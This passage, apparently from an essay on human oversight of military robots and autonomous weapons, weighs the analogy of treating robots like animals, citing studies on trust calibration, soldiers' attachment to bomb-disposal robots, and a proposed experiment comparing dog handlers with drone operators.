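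*Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming* (Lum, 2023) makes the best case for thinking of robots as animals. Most people have spent far more time with animals than with robots, so they are better at recognising when a task is beyond an animal. They also expect less of animals and are less frustrated by their failures. Someone who thinks of a robot as a kind of dog might therefore trust it about as much as it deserves. This could correct people's tendency to begin with unrealistically high expectations of machines. For example, an overseer who thinks of a radar-seeking munition as a dog chasing a signal is unlikely to assume that it will notice a school below.

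People learn to read animals through long shared experience, which can mislead them about machines. Billings and colleagues divide trust in an animal into two parts, knowing how it will respond and trusting oneself to interpret its behaviour. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and bred them partly for how they get on with humans, so a handler's sense that a dog is uneasy is often useful evidence. The same handler may feel just as strongly that something is wrong when a drone pauses before a turn, though it is only waiting for a satellite signal. Even long experience with an animal can fail. Billings and colleagues mention Tilikum, the killer whale that killed its trainer in 2010.

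Some soldiers became so attached to their bomb-disposal robots that they insisted on getting the same one back after a repair. This would be sensible with a dog, because a replacement would behave differently, but getting the same robot back probably makes no difference to the work. The attachment could also do harm if a crew kept a faulty robot out of loyalty.

Making robots more like animals could strengthen these feelings without making them more accurate. *Designing Man's New Best Friend* (de Visser, Topoglu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people would interact better with the robot dog Aibo if it was introduced as a puppy or made to look more like a real dog. Better interaction is a reasonable goal for a companion robot, but for a weapon it is useful only if it helps the overseer foresee mistakes. *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams* (Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval,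 2021) is more hopeful about military uses. It reviews psychological theories of how treating machines as humanlike could help soldiers communicate naturally with them. Treating a drone this way might well help a soldier under fire understand its signals faster, provided the designers have tied each signal to something the drone has measured.

Lum compares robots to animals partly because neither can communicate in natural language, but software now can. A weapon could report to its overseer, in fluent English, that it has high confidence in a target. A handler's experience with dogs would not help the overseer judge whether the report was true, because dogs cannot make such reports.

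In 2016, *The Application And Extension Of The Human-Animal Team Model*, by Kapalo, Phillips and Fiore, was still suggesting ways to test the model empirically. For weapons, one useful test would be to show dog handlers and drone operators the same recordings of a drone's flight, stop each recording before the drone identifies a target, and ask whether the drone is about to make a mistake. If the handlers did better than operators with the same amount of practice on the drone, some of their skill with animals would have carried over. If they were more confident but no more accurate, that would be a reason to keep the comparison with animals out of training.
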